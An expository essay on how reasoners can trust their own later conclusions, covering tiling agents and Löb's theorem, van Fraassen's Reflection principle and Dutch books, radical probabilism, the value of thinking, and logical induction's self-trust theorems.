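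By this definition, the woman trusts herself to do tomorrow's accounts as long as she would not choose to make any available change to how she adds. She can trust herself and still expect 20 of her next 100 totals to be wrong. She is trusting her process and her later decisions, and that process can include checks such as adding every column twice.

Demski and colleagues keep the Vingean principle, a requirement from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that a theory of trust must allow for an earlier agent that can't predict what a later one will do. The earlier agent has to trust the later one on general grounds, such as how it makes decisions. Without this requirement, we would learn little about thinking from the result, because there is no point in thinking when the outcome is already known.

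Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. An example explains why they didn't choose something more familiar. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being a payer is worth

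0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

But once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $10, and an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would like to change its later self, even though it doesn't expect that self to make any mistake by its own standards. So it doesn't trust that self in Demski and colleagues' sense. An updateless agent pays, so it doesn't need to constrain its later self in advance.

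Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete policy all at once, with a plan for every situation it might meet. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Suppose one policy has the agent rewrite its code on Monday so that it will pay up on Friday. Another policy has the agent make the same outward motions on Monday, leave its code alone, and pay up on Friday anyway. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so they are equally good. Every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative of this kind, so the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself.

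The proof is only a few lines long, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. The agent makes a single choice that covers everything, so an earlier agent never has to trust a decision made by a later one. Also, no realistic agent could work out its response to every possible situation in advance.

In the second theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button, then has its memory of the choice erased and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other self pressing red, it expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) from green, so it will press red when q is more than two thirds. Both selves can reason this way and end up with $5 instead of $10,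 so such an agent would have a good reason to change itself.

To exclude these cases, Demski and colleagues assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. From this assumption and fairness, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they complain that the result depends almost entirely on the first assumption. The agent trusts itself because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", rather than because of anything about how it decides.

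I think the complaint is justified. An agent with good reason to expect its choices to coordinate well has no reason to interfere with them, but the puzzle was how it could have such a reason, and the theorem assumes that it does.

In their third theorem, they try to do better. The agent knows that its later self will also choose by maximising expected value, but not which action it will choose. It concludes from this rule that it can leave its later self alone, which does satisfy the Vingean principle. The theorem still needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one choice, and that choice can't be a further self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later best action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found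 it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to some amount, the agent might prefer to modify itself, but its expected gain from doing so is no greater than that amount. For the agent to end up leaving itself alone, the error has to shrink towards zero as it learns, for all the available modifications together. The argument doesn't guarantee this.

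Löb's theorem doesn't rule out these results, because they don't require the agent to prove that whatever it concludes is true. The agent only compares expected values. It still needs expectations about its own expectations, which raises the question of what a probabilistic reasoner can consistently believe about itself.

### Is the obstacle a misunderstanding?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that there was never a real problem. A formal logic is a set of symbols and rules for manipulating them, and it can't fix what the symbols refer to. Its soundness depends on what they refer to, so the logic shouldn't be expected to establish its own soundness. For example, a chess program that lacks the castling rule will sometimes reach false conclusions about a game by valid steps. According to the essay, every agent that uses a logic must simply believe, outside the logic,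 that it is sound. The essay compares this to Hume's problem of induction, since people can't prove from first principles that their reasoning fits the world, but they reason anyway. Once A has this belief, it can rely on any proof in its logic, including one of B's.

In the long discussion that follows the essay, a critic asks what the outside belief does. If it doesn't affect how A acts, it is useless. If it does, then A really acts on a stronger logic, made up of the old one plus the claim that the old one is sound. A can then trust an agent that uses only the old logic, but it still can't trust one that reasons as A itself now does, which was the original problem.

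The essay's author replies that it doesn't matter what else B believes, as long as B acts only on proofs in the old logic. The critic answers that either B's reasoning is then more limited than A's, or A is under the same restriction and can't justify switching B on. The critic seems right to me about the agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, which do nothing without a proof. The author accepts their mathematics and Löb's theorem, so the only remaining option is to propose a different kind of agent, which the essay doesn't do.

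The critic also usefully distinguishes the logic an agent acts on from the logic it would endorse if asked. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how it works. Similarly, a proof-based agent can use all of its logic but explicitly endorse only a weaker part. Although people can live comfortably with this gap, it is a serious problem for an agent that needs an explicit endorsement before it delegates anything.

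The author's best argument is that trusting an agent can't mean proving in advance that its conclusions are true, because by that definition no consistent agent of this kind trusts itself. An agent that really didn't trust itself would waste a lot of time second-guessing its own actions. The critic at first insisted that trust means willingness to rely on someone for critical tasks, and that the agents in the 2013 paper fail this test. The critic later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that in the paper's own wording, Löb's theorem only *seems* to present one.

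That concession is fair, and *Understanding Trust* shows how much depends on the definition. But an agent needs more than a new definition to decide when to delegate. One could build an agent that relies on its successor's proofs out of habit, without proof that this is safe. It would be consistent and would often do well, but it would need some protection against putting everything off indefinitely.

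### Estimates in place of proofs

Mathematicians often use nearly deductive reasoning to form opinions about claims they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around 10,000, roughly one number in nine is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, about one in 85 pairs of numbers that differ by 2 would be twin primes, so one would expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four. The same reasoning suggests that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many twin primes.

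The "if" is called the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until a connection is found. A connection may always turn up later. The presumption also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of *neighbouring* numbers that are both prime. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A reasoner of this kind can therefore give a claim probability 1 and still have to withdraw it after a moment's thought.

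Christiano and colleagues would like to find a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which new arguments can change. They also consider whether an estimator could trust itself, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. One plausible reason is that the theorem depends on a step from "I can prove P" to P, which settles P permanently. An estimator that trusted its later estimates would only match its present guess to what it expected them to be, and it could revise both.

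But nobody had such an estimator when they wrote. They list six properties that a good one should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of none that has all six. They leave out a seventh, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they expect that even the best estimator would sometimes become less accurate after considering a valid argument. For instance, an argument may expose only one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out. So an estimator could have good reason to trust its way of thinking even though the next argument it considers might make its estimate worse.

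## Can one expect to change one's mind by thinking and trust oneself throughout?

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator whose present guess matches what it expects its later guesses to be. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for people, which he called Reflection, in 1984. Suppose someone asks the woman who adds columns whether 8,051 is prime. She checks that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. About half the numbers of this size that pass that test are prime, so she gives 0.5 credence to its being prime. She expects her credence to change once she tries larger divisors.

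Reflection is a rule about what her credence should be now, on the supposition that it will have some particular value later:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Here A is the claim that 8,051 is prime, P₀ stands for her present credences and P₁ for her later ones. On the supposition that she will end up 90 percent confident in A, she should be 90 percent confident in it now. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) describes someone who follows this rule as treating her future self as an expert about everything. So she trusts her later conclusions.

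If an agent who trusts her own thinking knew what her later credence would be, she should adopt it at once. If she doesn't know, her present credence should be the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence is now 0.5, and she thinks ten minutes of arithmetic is equally likely to leave her at 0.9 or at 0.1. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so she has no reason to change her mind yet, even if she is certain that she is about to. If she thought she had a three-in-four chance of ending at 0.9, the average would be 0.7, and she should move to 0.7 before doing any arithmetic.

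### Which way, and how far

The online essay *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that people can still sometimes predict which way their own opinion will move. Someone who is fairly sure of a universal law can expect to become slightly surer of it each time she looks for a counterexample, because she will probably not find one. But there is a small chance that she will find one and her confidence will collapse, and that possible loss balances the small gains she expects.

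The same thing happens with 8,051. If it isn't prime, it has a prime factor no larger than 89, which leaves 20 primes to try, starting with 11. About one in eleven of the numbers she can't yet rule out is divisible by 11. If 11 divides 8,051, her credence that it is prime drops from 0.5 to 0. If it doesn't, her credence rises to 0.55. So she can be 91 percent sure that the next division will make her more confident, even though the average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is still 0.5.

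Each failure to find a factor of 8,051 is evidence that the number is prime, though no single division could prove it. Since finding a factor would lower the agent's confidence that 8,051 is prime, failing to find one must raise it. The essay makes the general point that a test can be informative even if it can only give a positive result or no result.

If the woman made no mistakes, she would try the 18 primes from 11 to 79 without success. By then she should be about 96 percent confident that 8,051 is prime, because nearly all numbers of this size with no factor below 80 are prime. Then she would try 83 and find that 8,051 is 83 × 97. She would have been right to become more confident after each failed division, even though the number is not prime.

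### The bookmaker who buys low

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection by showing that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who violates it. Suppose the woman thinks she has an even chance of ending at 0.9, but her credence that 8,051 is prime is only 0.5 even on the supposition that she does. The bookmaker offers her three deals:

- Now, he buys from her for 0.5 a ticket that pays 1 if 8,051 is prime. They agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't end at 0.9.
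- Also now, he bets her 0.2 at even odds that she won't end at 0.9.
- Later, if she does end at 0.9, he sells the ticket back to her for 0.9.

She considers each deal fair when he offers it. If her credence doesn't end at 0.9, they cancel the sale and she loses 0.2 on the bet. If it does, she wins 0.2 on the bet but buys back for 0.9 what she sold for 0.5, so she still loses 0.2 overall. These deals form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In general, the loss is d(r − n), where r is the later credence, n is her present credence on the supposition that she will reach r, and d is the chance that she will. If n is larger than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of each deal.

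The bookmaker only needs to know what she thinks now and be there when she changes her mind, even if he knows nothing about prime numbers.

### A drug, a dinner and a mountain road

Reflection gives terrible advice in some cases. Briggs retells an example of Christensen's in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she is about to take the drug knows what her later credence will be, so according to Reflection, she should already be 99 percent confident that she can fly.

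Forgetting causes the same problem. In an example of William Talbott's, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later credence that he ate it tonight will therefore be 0.1. It would be absurd for him to lower his credence to 0.1 while the plate is in front of him.

A person can even foresee a bad change of opinion without expecting to forget anything. Frank Arntzenius imagined monks who toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of mountains. She is sent by the mountains, so she knows how the coin landed and that she will keep her real memories. But after she arrives, she won't be able to tell them from false ones, and her credence that she came by the mountains will drop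 to 0.5.

Losing track of time can be enough to make someone's credence change in a way she foresaw. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Adam Elga argued that whenever she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. If so, she knows beforehand that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, attributes such problems mainly to her not knowing the time, rather than to her forgetting. He points out that the same model fits someone who forgets nothing but can't tell whether one round of an experiment has passed or two. He argues that the intuitions behind Reflection depend on people both remembering what they knew and knowing the time.

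Van Fraassen (1995) likened most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen still defended Reflection, but with an argument that doesn't depend on bets.

### Self-doubt without incoherence

Briggs keeps a qualified version of the principle. A person should follow Reflection if she is certain that she will update by conditionalizing, and only on truths. Given some idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own present credences, this version follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Neither someone about to take LSQ nor the man with the spaghetti meets these conditions.

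Hardly anyone is certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who aren't:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to be too high. Briggs illustrates this with a case of Patrick Maher's, in which a magician called Persi claims to know how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he is guessing. But he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. He is right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses, so he is right 95 percent of the time. If you suppose that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95, so D is 0.05.

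Briggs admits that this rule follows trivially from the probability calculus. It is still useful because it shows that one can distrust one's later conclusions to a degree. It also separates distrust from mere reluctance to change one's mind. In a case based on one by Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university believes he has made a great discovery, but he knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that the scientist should become less confident now, without waiting for the contrary evidence, if he expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly.

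This leaves the question of why the bookmaker can exploit people who have good reason to violate Reflection. One answer is that bets made at different times don't reveal anything wrong. Christensen compares a person whose opinions change from day to day with two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could reason or plan if her present opinions were no more connected to her later self than to a stranger.

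Briggs answers that a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because his beliefs can't both be true. A man who believes that he *has* two such beliefs is only self-doubting, because he may be right. According to Briggs, a person who violates Reflection is similarly self-doubting, since she suspects that she will later fail to conditionalize. She ought to suspect this if someone might drug her.

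The bookmaker is guaranteed a profit only because he can sell the ticket back to the woman in exactly the cases where she has reached a credence that she now distrusts. Without that last sale, she could come out ahead. If she ended at 0.9 and 8,051 turned out not to be prime, she would keep the 0.5 he paid for the ticket and win 0.2 on the bet.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects instead that the argument relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person who violates Reflection but conditionalizes doesn't face a sure loss, though a person who updates in some other way still does. If either criticism is right, someone can distrust her later conclusions without being incoherent now. But neither shows that this distrust is harmless, and it will harm the woman if she has to act on the result of her arithmetic.

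### Changing one's mind with nothing new to go on

The reasons given so far for trusting later conclusions depend on new evidence. Briggs's conditions require the person to learn something true and to conditionalize on it. But the woman has already seen the number 8,051 and won't observe anything else about it. A logically omniscient agent in her position would have nothing to work out.

This idealisation troubled the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of credences. If someone has to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires her to bet as though she had already calculated it, even if the calculation would cost more than she could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox, and he suspected that it couldn't.

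Ian Hacking's 1967 reply, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, suggested replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. By that standard, both "8,051 is prime" and "8,051 is not prime" are possible for the woman until she finds a factor. She can divide her credence between them, and a bookmaker who knows no more arithmetic than she does can't exploit her. Hacking also observed that the rules for credences at a single time don't determine how credences should change. It takes a further assumption to get from "my credence in A given E is 0.9" to "if I learn E, I will have credence 0.9 in A".

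I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. One of his examples was computer chess. All the information about who will win with best play is on the board, but a program that looks further ahead may still change its estimate of White's chances. Good considered such probabilities indispensable because nobody has time to finish the calculation.

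Richard Jeffrey went further in a theory that he called radical probabilism. He started from perception. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may become 80 percent confident that it is green without becoming *certain* of anything that would justify the 80 percent. She can't describe exactly what she saw, and she could be mistaken about how it looked. So Jeffrey gave a rule for updating on a change in credence that falls short of certainty. If a person's credence in A changes to c, her new credence in any other claim B becomes

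c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not-A).

This rule also works when the change comes from thinking. Suppose the woman thinks a quiz book is right 95 percent of the time about whether a number is prime, both for primes and for other numbers. While her credence that 8,051 is prime is 0.5, her credence that the book lists it as prime is also 0.5. If doing arithmetic raises the first credence to 0.9, the second should rise to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. When c is 1, the rule is ordinary conditionalization.

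Jeffrey didn't think people always had to follow even this rule. The rule assumes that the woman's view of how A bears on B stays the same, and further thought might change that too. The betting argument for conditionalization applies to someone who has settled in advance how she will respond to each thing she might learn. If her plan is anything other than to conditionalize, a bookmaker who knows the plan can exploit it. But a person about to think hard about something often has no such plan. If she knew how each line of thought would affect her opinions, she would already have done much of the thinking.

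This seems to let people believe anything they like. If the woman can move from 0.5 to 0.9 without new evidence or a rule, it is hard to see what is wrong with getting there by taking a pill. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can answer a related objection, that it is inconsistent to treat probabilities as subjective and also treat some probability judgements as better than others.

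Reflection helps to distinguish the two cases. A radical probabilist can trust the conclusions she would reach by what she considers good thinking, and distrust those a pill would give her. Skyrms showed that in a theory of this kind, a version of Reflection still follows from the requirement to avoid sure losses. So her present credences must fit with what she expects of her later ones, even though she has no rule for getting from one credence to the next. Reflection describes what it would mean for her to trust a way of thinking, but not which ways of thinking are good.

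### What ten minutes' arithmetic is worth

Suppose someone offers to sell the woman, for 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if 8,051 is prime. At credence 0.5, she expects to lose 0.1 by buying it, so she should refuse if she has to decide at once. But she can do the divisions in her head first. She often makes mistakes this way, so she expects her credence to end at 0.9 if she finds no factor and at 0.1 if she seems to find one. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

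If she trusts the conclusion she will reach, she has reason to think first. Half the time she will end at 0.9 and buy the ticket, with an expected profit of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other half she will end at 0.1 and refuse it. So the chance to think is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to her. If ten minutes of her time are worth more than that, she should refuse the ticket and do something else. This is how Good recommended accounting for the cost of thinking.

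But suppose she thinks her mental arithmetic is so bad that when she ends at 0.9, the claim is true only half the time. If she ends there, she will still buy the ticket, because she will then be 90 percent confident. From her present point of view, though, she would be paying 0.6 for something worth 0.5. She has a one-in-two chance of ending at 0.9, so thinking first loses her 0.05 on average, and she would do better to refuse the ticket now.

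In both cases, her present credence is 0.5 and her later credences average 0.5. That match isn't enough for her to trust her thinking, because a pill that put her at 0.9 or 0.1 at random would produce it too. Green and Hitchcock's "Rational Joe", whom Briggs discusses, expects to overestimate the strength of his evidence by as much as he underestimates it. This makes the average right, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular high credence deserves to be high. To trust her result, the woman has to think the claim is more likely to be true when she ends at 0.9 than when she ends at 0.1.

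The same difference shows up in accuracy, even if she never bets. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 now. If she trusts her later credences, she expects thinking to reduce it to 0.09. If she thinks the claim will be true only half the time, whatever credence she ends up with, she expects thinking to raise it to 0.41, so she would be better off not thinking about the claim.

In 1967 Good proved a general theorem about when it pays to wait. If evidence costs nothing, and a person will conditionalize on it and then choose the option that looks best to her, she can't expect to do worse by looking at the evidence before she decides. She expects to do better if some result might change her choice in a way that matters. The proof has three steps:

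1. Whatever option she favours now will still be available after she has seen the evidence.
2. Once she has seen it, she will choose an option that she then expects to be at least as good as her present favourite.
3. Her present view of each option is the average of her possible later views, so the later choice must look at least as good from where she stands now.

For example, if the ticket cost 0.95, thinking would neither help nor harm the woman, because she would refuse the ticket whatever she concluded.

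Skyrms extended the theorem to a person who can't say what evidence she will get, if any, or what rule she will follow. The proof still works if Reflection replaces conditionalization. If she supposes that she will later have certain credences, she must now judge her options as those credences imply. On that supposition, she also agrees now that whatever she later chooses will be the best choice. So the theorem applies to thinking as well as to looking, as long as she trusts her later conclusions and thinking uses up nothing she values.

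In 2014 Simon Huttegger argued in the other direction, from the value of learning to a condition like Reflection. If the woman never expects to be worse off for leaving a decision to her later self, whatever the decision, then her present credences must fit with her later ones as that condition requires. She doesn't need complete trust to benefit from thinking about the 0.6 ticket. If the claim were true only 70 percent of the time when her credence ended at 0.9, she would still gain 0.05 on average. But if the ticket cost 0.8, she would still buy it when her credence ended at 0.9, and she would lose 0.05 on average.

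Too little confidence can also be costly. Suppose the claim is always true when she ends at 0.9 and never true when she ends at 0.1. Someone offers her the ticket for 0.95, with a refund unless she ends at 0.9. She should accept before she does the arithmetic, because she expects to gain 0.025. If she waits until afterwards to decide, she will refuse, because she will be only 90 percent confident.

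Huttegger's later paper, *Superconditioning* (2024), shows that a change of opinion can be represented as conditionalizing if and only if the earlier and later credences satisfy a general form of Reflection. So if the woman trusts her later credences, her ten minutes of arithmetic can work like opening an envelope with a fallible answer inside. Beforehand, she gives credence 0.45 to 8,051 being prime and her ending up 0.9 confident that it is, and 0.05 to its not being prime and her ending up equally confident that it is. If she conditionalizes on ending at 0.9, her credence that it is prime becomes 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the same credence she reaches by doing the arithmetic. If she distrusts her arithmetic, each of those two initial credences is 0.25, and conditionalizing would leave her at 0.5.

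These results assume that she knows what her later credences are once she has them. (If she may also be unsure whether they are the *rational* ones, Reflection can fail, because finding out what the rational credences are might tell her something that those credences don't take into account.)

The woman can't learn from any of this whether she should trust her mental arithmetic. She could find out by keeping a record, as she did with her accounts, of how well she does on other numbers of about the same size. But she would have to assume that 8,051 is no harder than the others, and it is harder than most because its smallest prime factor is 83, the second-to-last prime she has to try.

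## Can a computable reasoner trust beliefs it has not yet formed?

The woman tested whether 8,051 is prime by trying the divisors in order. Suppose instead that someone else does the mathematics and tells her only some of his results. He proves everything he tells her, so she never hears anything false, but by choosing carefully what to prove, he can move her credence up and down for as long as he likes.

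### The selective prover

Abram Demski described this problem for any Bayesian reasoner that runs as a computer program. The reasoner has credences in the sentences of arithmetic and conditionalizes on each theorem the prover shows it. It handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly, but it doesn't know every theorem in advance.

Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.5 in a claim A that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The prover finds a consequence of A, B, that the reasoner thinks is only 50 percent likely given A, and proves "if A, then B". Before the proof, the reasoner gave 0.25 to A and B both being true, 0.25 to A being true without B, and 0.5 to A being false. The theorem rules out the second possibility, so the reasoner's credence in A drops to 0.25/0.75, or one third. The prover then does the same with a consequence of "not A", which brings the credence in A back to a half, and repeats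 both steps.

The prover will never run out of suitable theorems. If there were no such B, the reasoner's credence conditional on A would be more than 0.5 for everything that follows from A and less than 0.5 for everything A rules out. Its credences would then separate A's consequences from the claims A refutes, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic. So the reasoner always underrates some consequence of A. If it knew about the prover, it would have little reason to trust its later credence in A, which depends on what he chooses to prove.

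Part of the trouble is that the reasoner ignores that somebody chose which theorem to prove. Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian reasoner that avoids this, and Demski called it an untrollable mathematician. It imagines that someone draws sentences at random and announces each one unless it contradicts the earlier ones, so it treats a proof of a sentence as news that the sentence was drawn. Any claim that is still possible has some fixed chance of being drawn next, and if drawn, it would count as true permanently. The reasoner's credence in the claim therefore can't fall below that chance, whatever the prover does, and its credences eventually settle.

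A program can't instead start with credences that already respect every theorem, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If a reasoner gave credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, any arithmetic formula that defined its credences would also define arithmetic truth, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no such formula exists. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker requirement based on what the axioms prove. Some credences that meet it can be defined in arithmetic, but no program can compute them. So a reasoner that runs on a computer will always have some credences that break the rules of logic, and can at most keep correcting them.

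### A market in theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that can trust beliefs it has not yet formed. The reasoner sets a price for every sentence of a formal language and revises its prices daily. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. A separate program slowly produces theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

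Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell, and the reasoner has to trade with them at its listed prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A tiny change in a price must also make only a small difference to a trader's orders.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover has proved the sentence, each share brings a profit of 50 cents, and the trader's gains grow without limit. Before the proof, the trader could lose at most what it had spent, a finite sum. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. They calculate these possible gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the theorems proved so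 far allow.

A trader can therefore profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares in one such sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that such a trader may win some money from it but not an unlimited amount. The usual betting arguments use a stricter standard, under which a reasoner must avoid every loss. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet that standard, because anyone who knows a theorem that the reasoner hasn't found can win some money by betting against it.

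The selective prover can't make a logical inductor's prices rise and fall forever. If the price of A repeatedly fell below 40 cents and then rose above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one without predicting when the price would turn. It would make at least 20 cents each time, so the price of every sentence must eventually settle, whatever order the theorems arrive in.

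Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for setting the prices. In outline, it does the following each day:

1. It takes the first few traders from a list of all the efficient ones, and takes more of them as the days go by.
2. It gives each a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. The budgets add up to a finite sum.
3. It combines all their orders into those of one big trader.
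4. It searches for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices exist because traders respond smoothly. If the big trader buys a share at 30 cents and sells it at 70, there is some price in between at which it does neither. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to many sentences at once. The algorithm tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds a set that is close enough. The big trader can then gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its total gain never exceeds $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too.

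### Betting on π

Given enough time, a program could determine whether a very late digit of π is a 7. Suppose the inductor has to price one such claim each day, long before the theorem prover reaches the digit. Suppose also that no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at that price and pay out $1 on about one in ten, making an average of 5 cents a share. The trader would have to limit how many unsettled bets it held at once, but it could still profit by waiting for them to settle.

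The inductor also learns that the ten possible digits exclude one another. If the ten prices added up to 95 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and be sure of getting $1 back. So the total approaches $1 long before anyone knows the digit.

In other cases the inductor can become nearly certain without a proof. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems without proving them, and their proofs get longer and longer. After a while, the inductor gives each new theorem a credence close to 1 by the time it appears on the list, no matter how much later its proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the ones he couldn't yet check.

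A track record can also mislead. In another of their examples, one sentence depends on whether a certain late digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every sentence credence 0.5. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences, which are all true or all false. By the end of that group, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far will have the same truth value. The reasoner's calibration looks poor, although it had no better credence to give. The woman's record of her own sums could mislead her in the same way if most of her mistakes had a single cause.

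### Trust in a later price

An inductor's future prices are the output of a program, so arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor can have credences about what they will be. Let n be today and m some later day, such as day n² or day 2ⁿ. Any rule for choosing m will do as long as a program can apply it in reasonable time. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that the inductor can define but may not yet be able to work out. The theorem on expected future expectations is

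Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ(X)].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. (X can be a different number each day, provided that an efficient program lists the definitions.) If X is 1 when a sentence φ is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes

Pₙ(φ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φ)].

So the inductor's credence in φ today comes to match the average of the credences it expects to have later, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires.

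As a simplified example, suppose the inductor sells φ for 50 cents today but expects its price on day m to be 60 cents. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents today for a promise of φ's price on day m. A trader sells it that promise, buys a share of φ for 50 cents, and has 10 cents left. On day m the trader sells the share and hands over the proceeds to fulfill the promise, so it keeps the 10 cents whatever the price is. If the inductor made this mistake repeatedly, the trader could exploit it.

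A match on average isn't enough for trust, as the example of the random pill showed. The self-trust theorem supplies what is missing. In a simplified form, it is

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". On the supposition that it will later be more than 90 percent confident of φ, the inductor comes to be at least about 90 percent confident now.

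Suppose the inductor gives 0.5 to its later credence in φ being above 0.9, but only 0.35 to that happening *and* φ being true. Its credence in φ, given that its later credence is above 0.9, is then only 0.7. A trader buys one share in the combined claim for 35 cents and sells nine tenths of a share in "the later credence will be above 0.9" for 45 cents, which leaves it 10 cents ahead. If the later credence isn't above 0.9, both claims are worthless and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If it is, the trader owes 90 cents, but its share in the combined claim is now worth as much as a share of φ, so it can sell that share for more than 90 cents.

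The inductor needs no extra rule to trust its later conclusions, because its later prices are good enough that it would lose money without limit by persistently distrusting them. The woman, by contrast, might have had good evidence that her mental arithmetic was poor. The theorems also assume that the inductor's program runs as written, so they don't justify the same trust for a reasoner that somebody might drug or reprogram.

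### A sentence about its own price

Traders have to respond smoothly to prices, so the trader in the last example can't jump from selling nothing at exactly 90 cents to selling a whole share just above it. It has to start selling gradually as the price rises past 90 cents. This restriction matters because no reasoner could trust itself with perfect precision.

Gödel's method can produce a sentence that amounts to "on day m, the inductor's credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor's price for the sentence, which is its credence, is below 50 cents on day m, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could tell exactly whether the price was below 50 cents would buy if it was and sell if it wasn't, so it could profit at any price the inductor set.

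Exact reflection also fails here, whatever credence the inductor will have in the sentence on day m. If that credence will be 0.6, the sentence is false, so the inductor's credence conditional on that should be 0, not 0.6. If it will be 0.3, the sentence is true, so the conditional credence should be 1.

Philosophers have used a similar sentence to show that two harmless-looking principles can conflict. The first is that credences should be coherent, and the second is that a reasoner should be certain of what its credences are. In 2013 Michael Caie used this conflict to argue against the first principle. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* attributes the conflict to the usual statement of the second, and shows that a version using a truth predicate is consistent.

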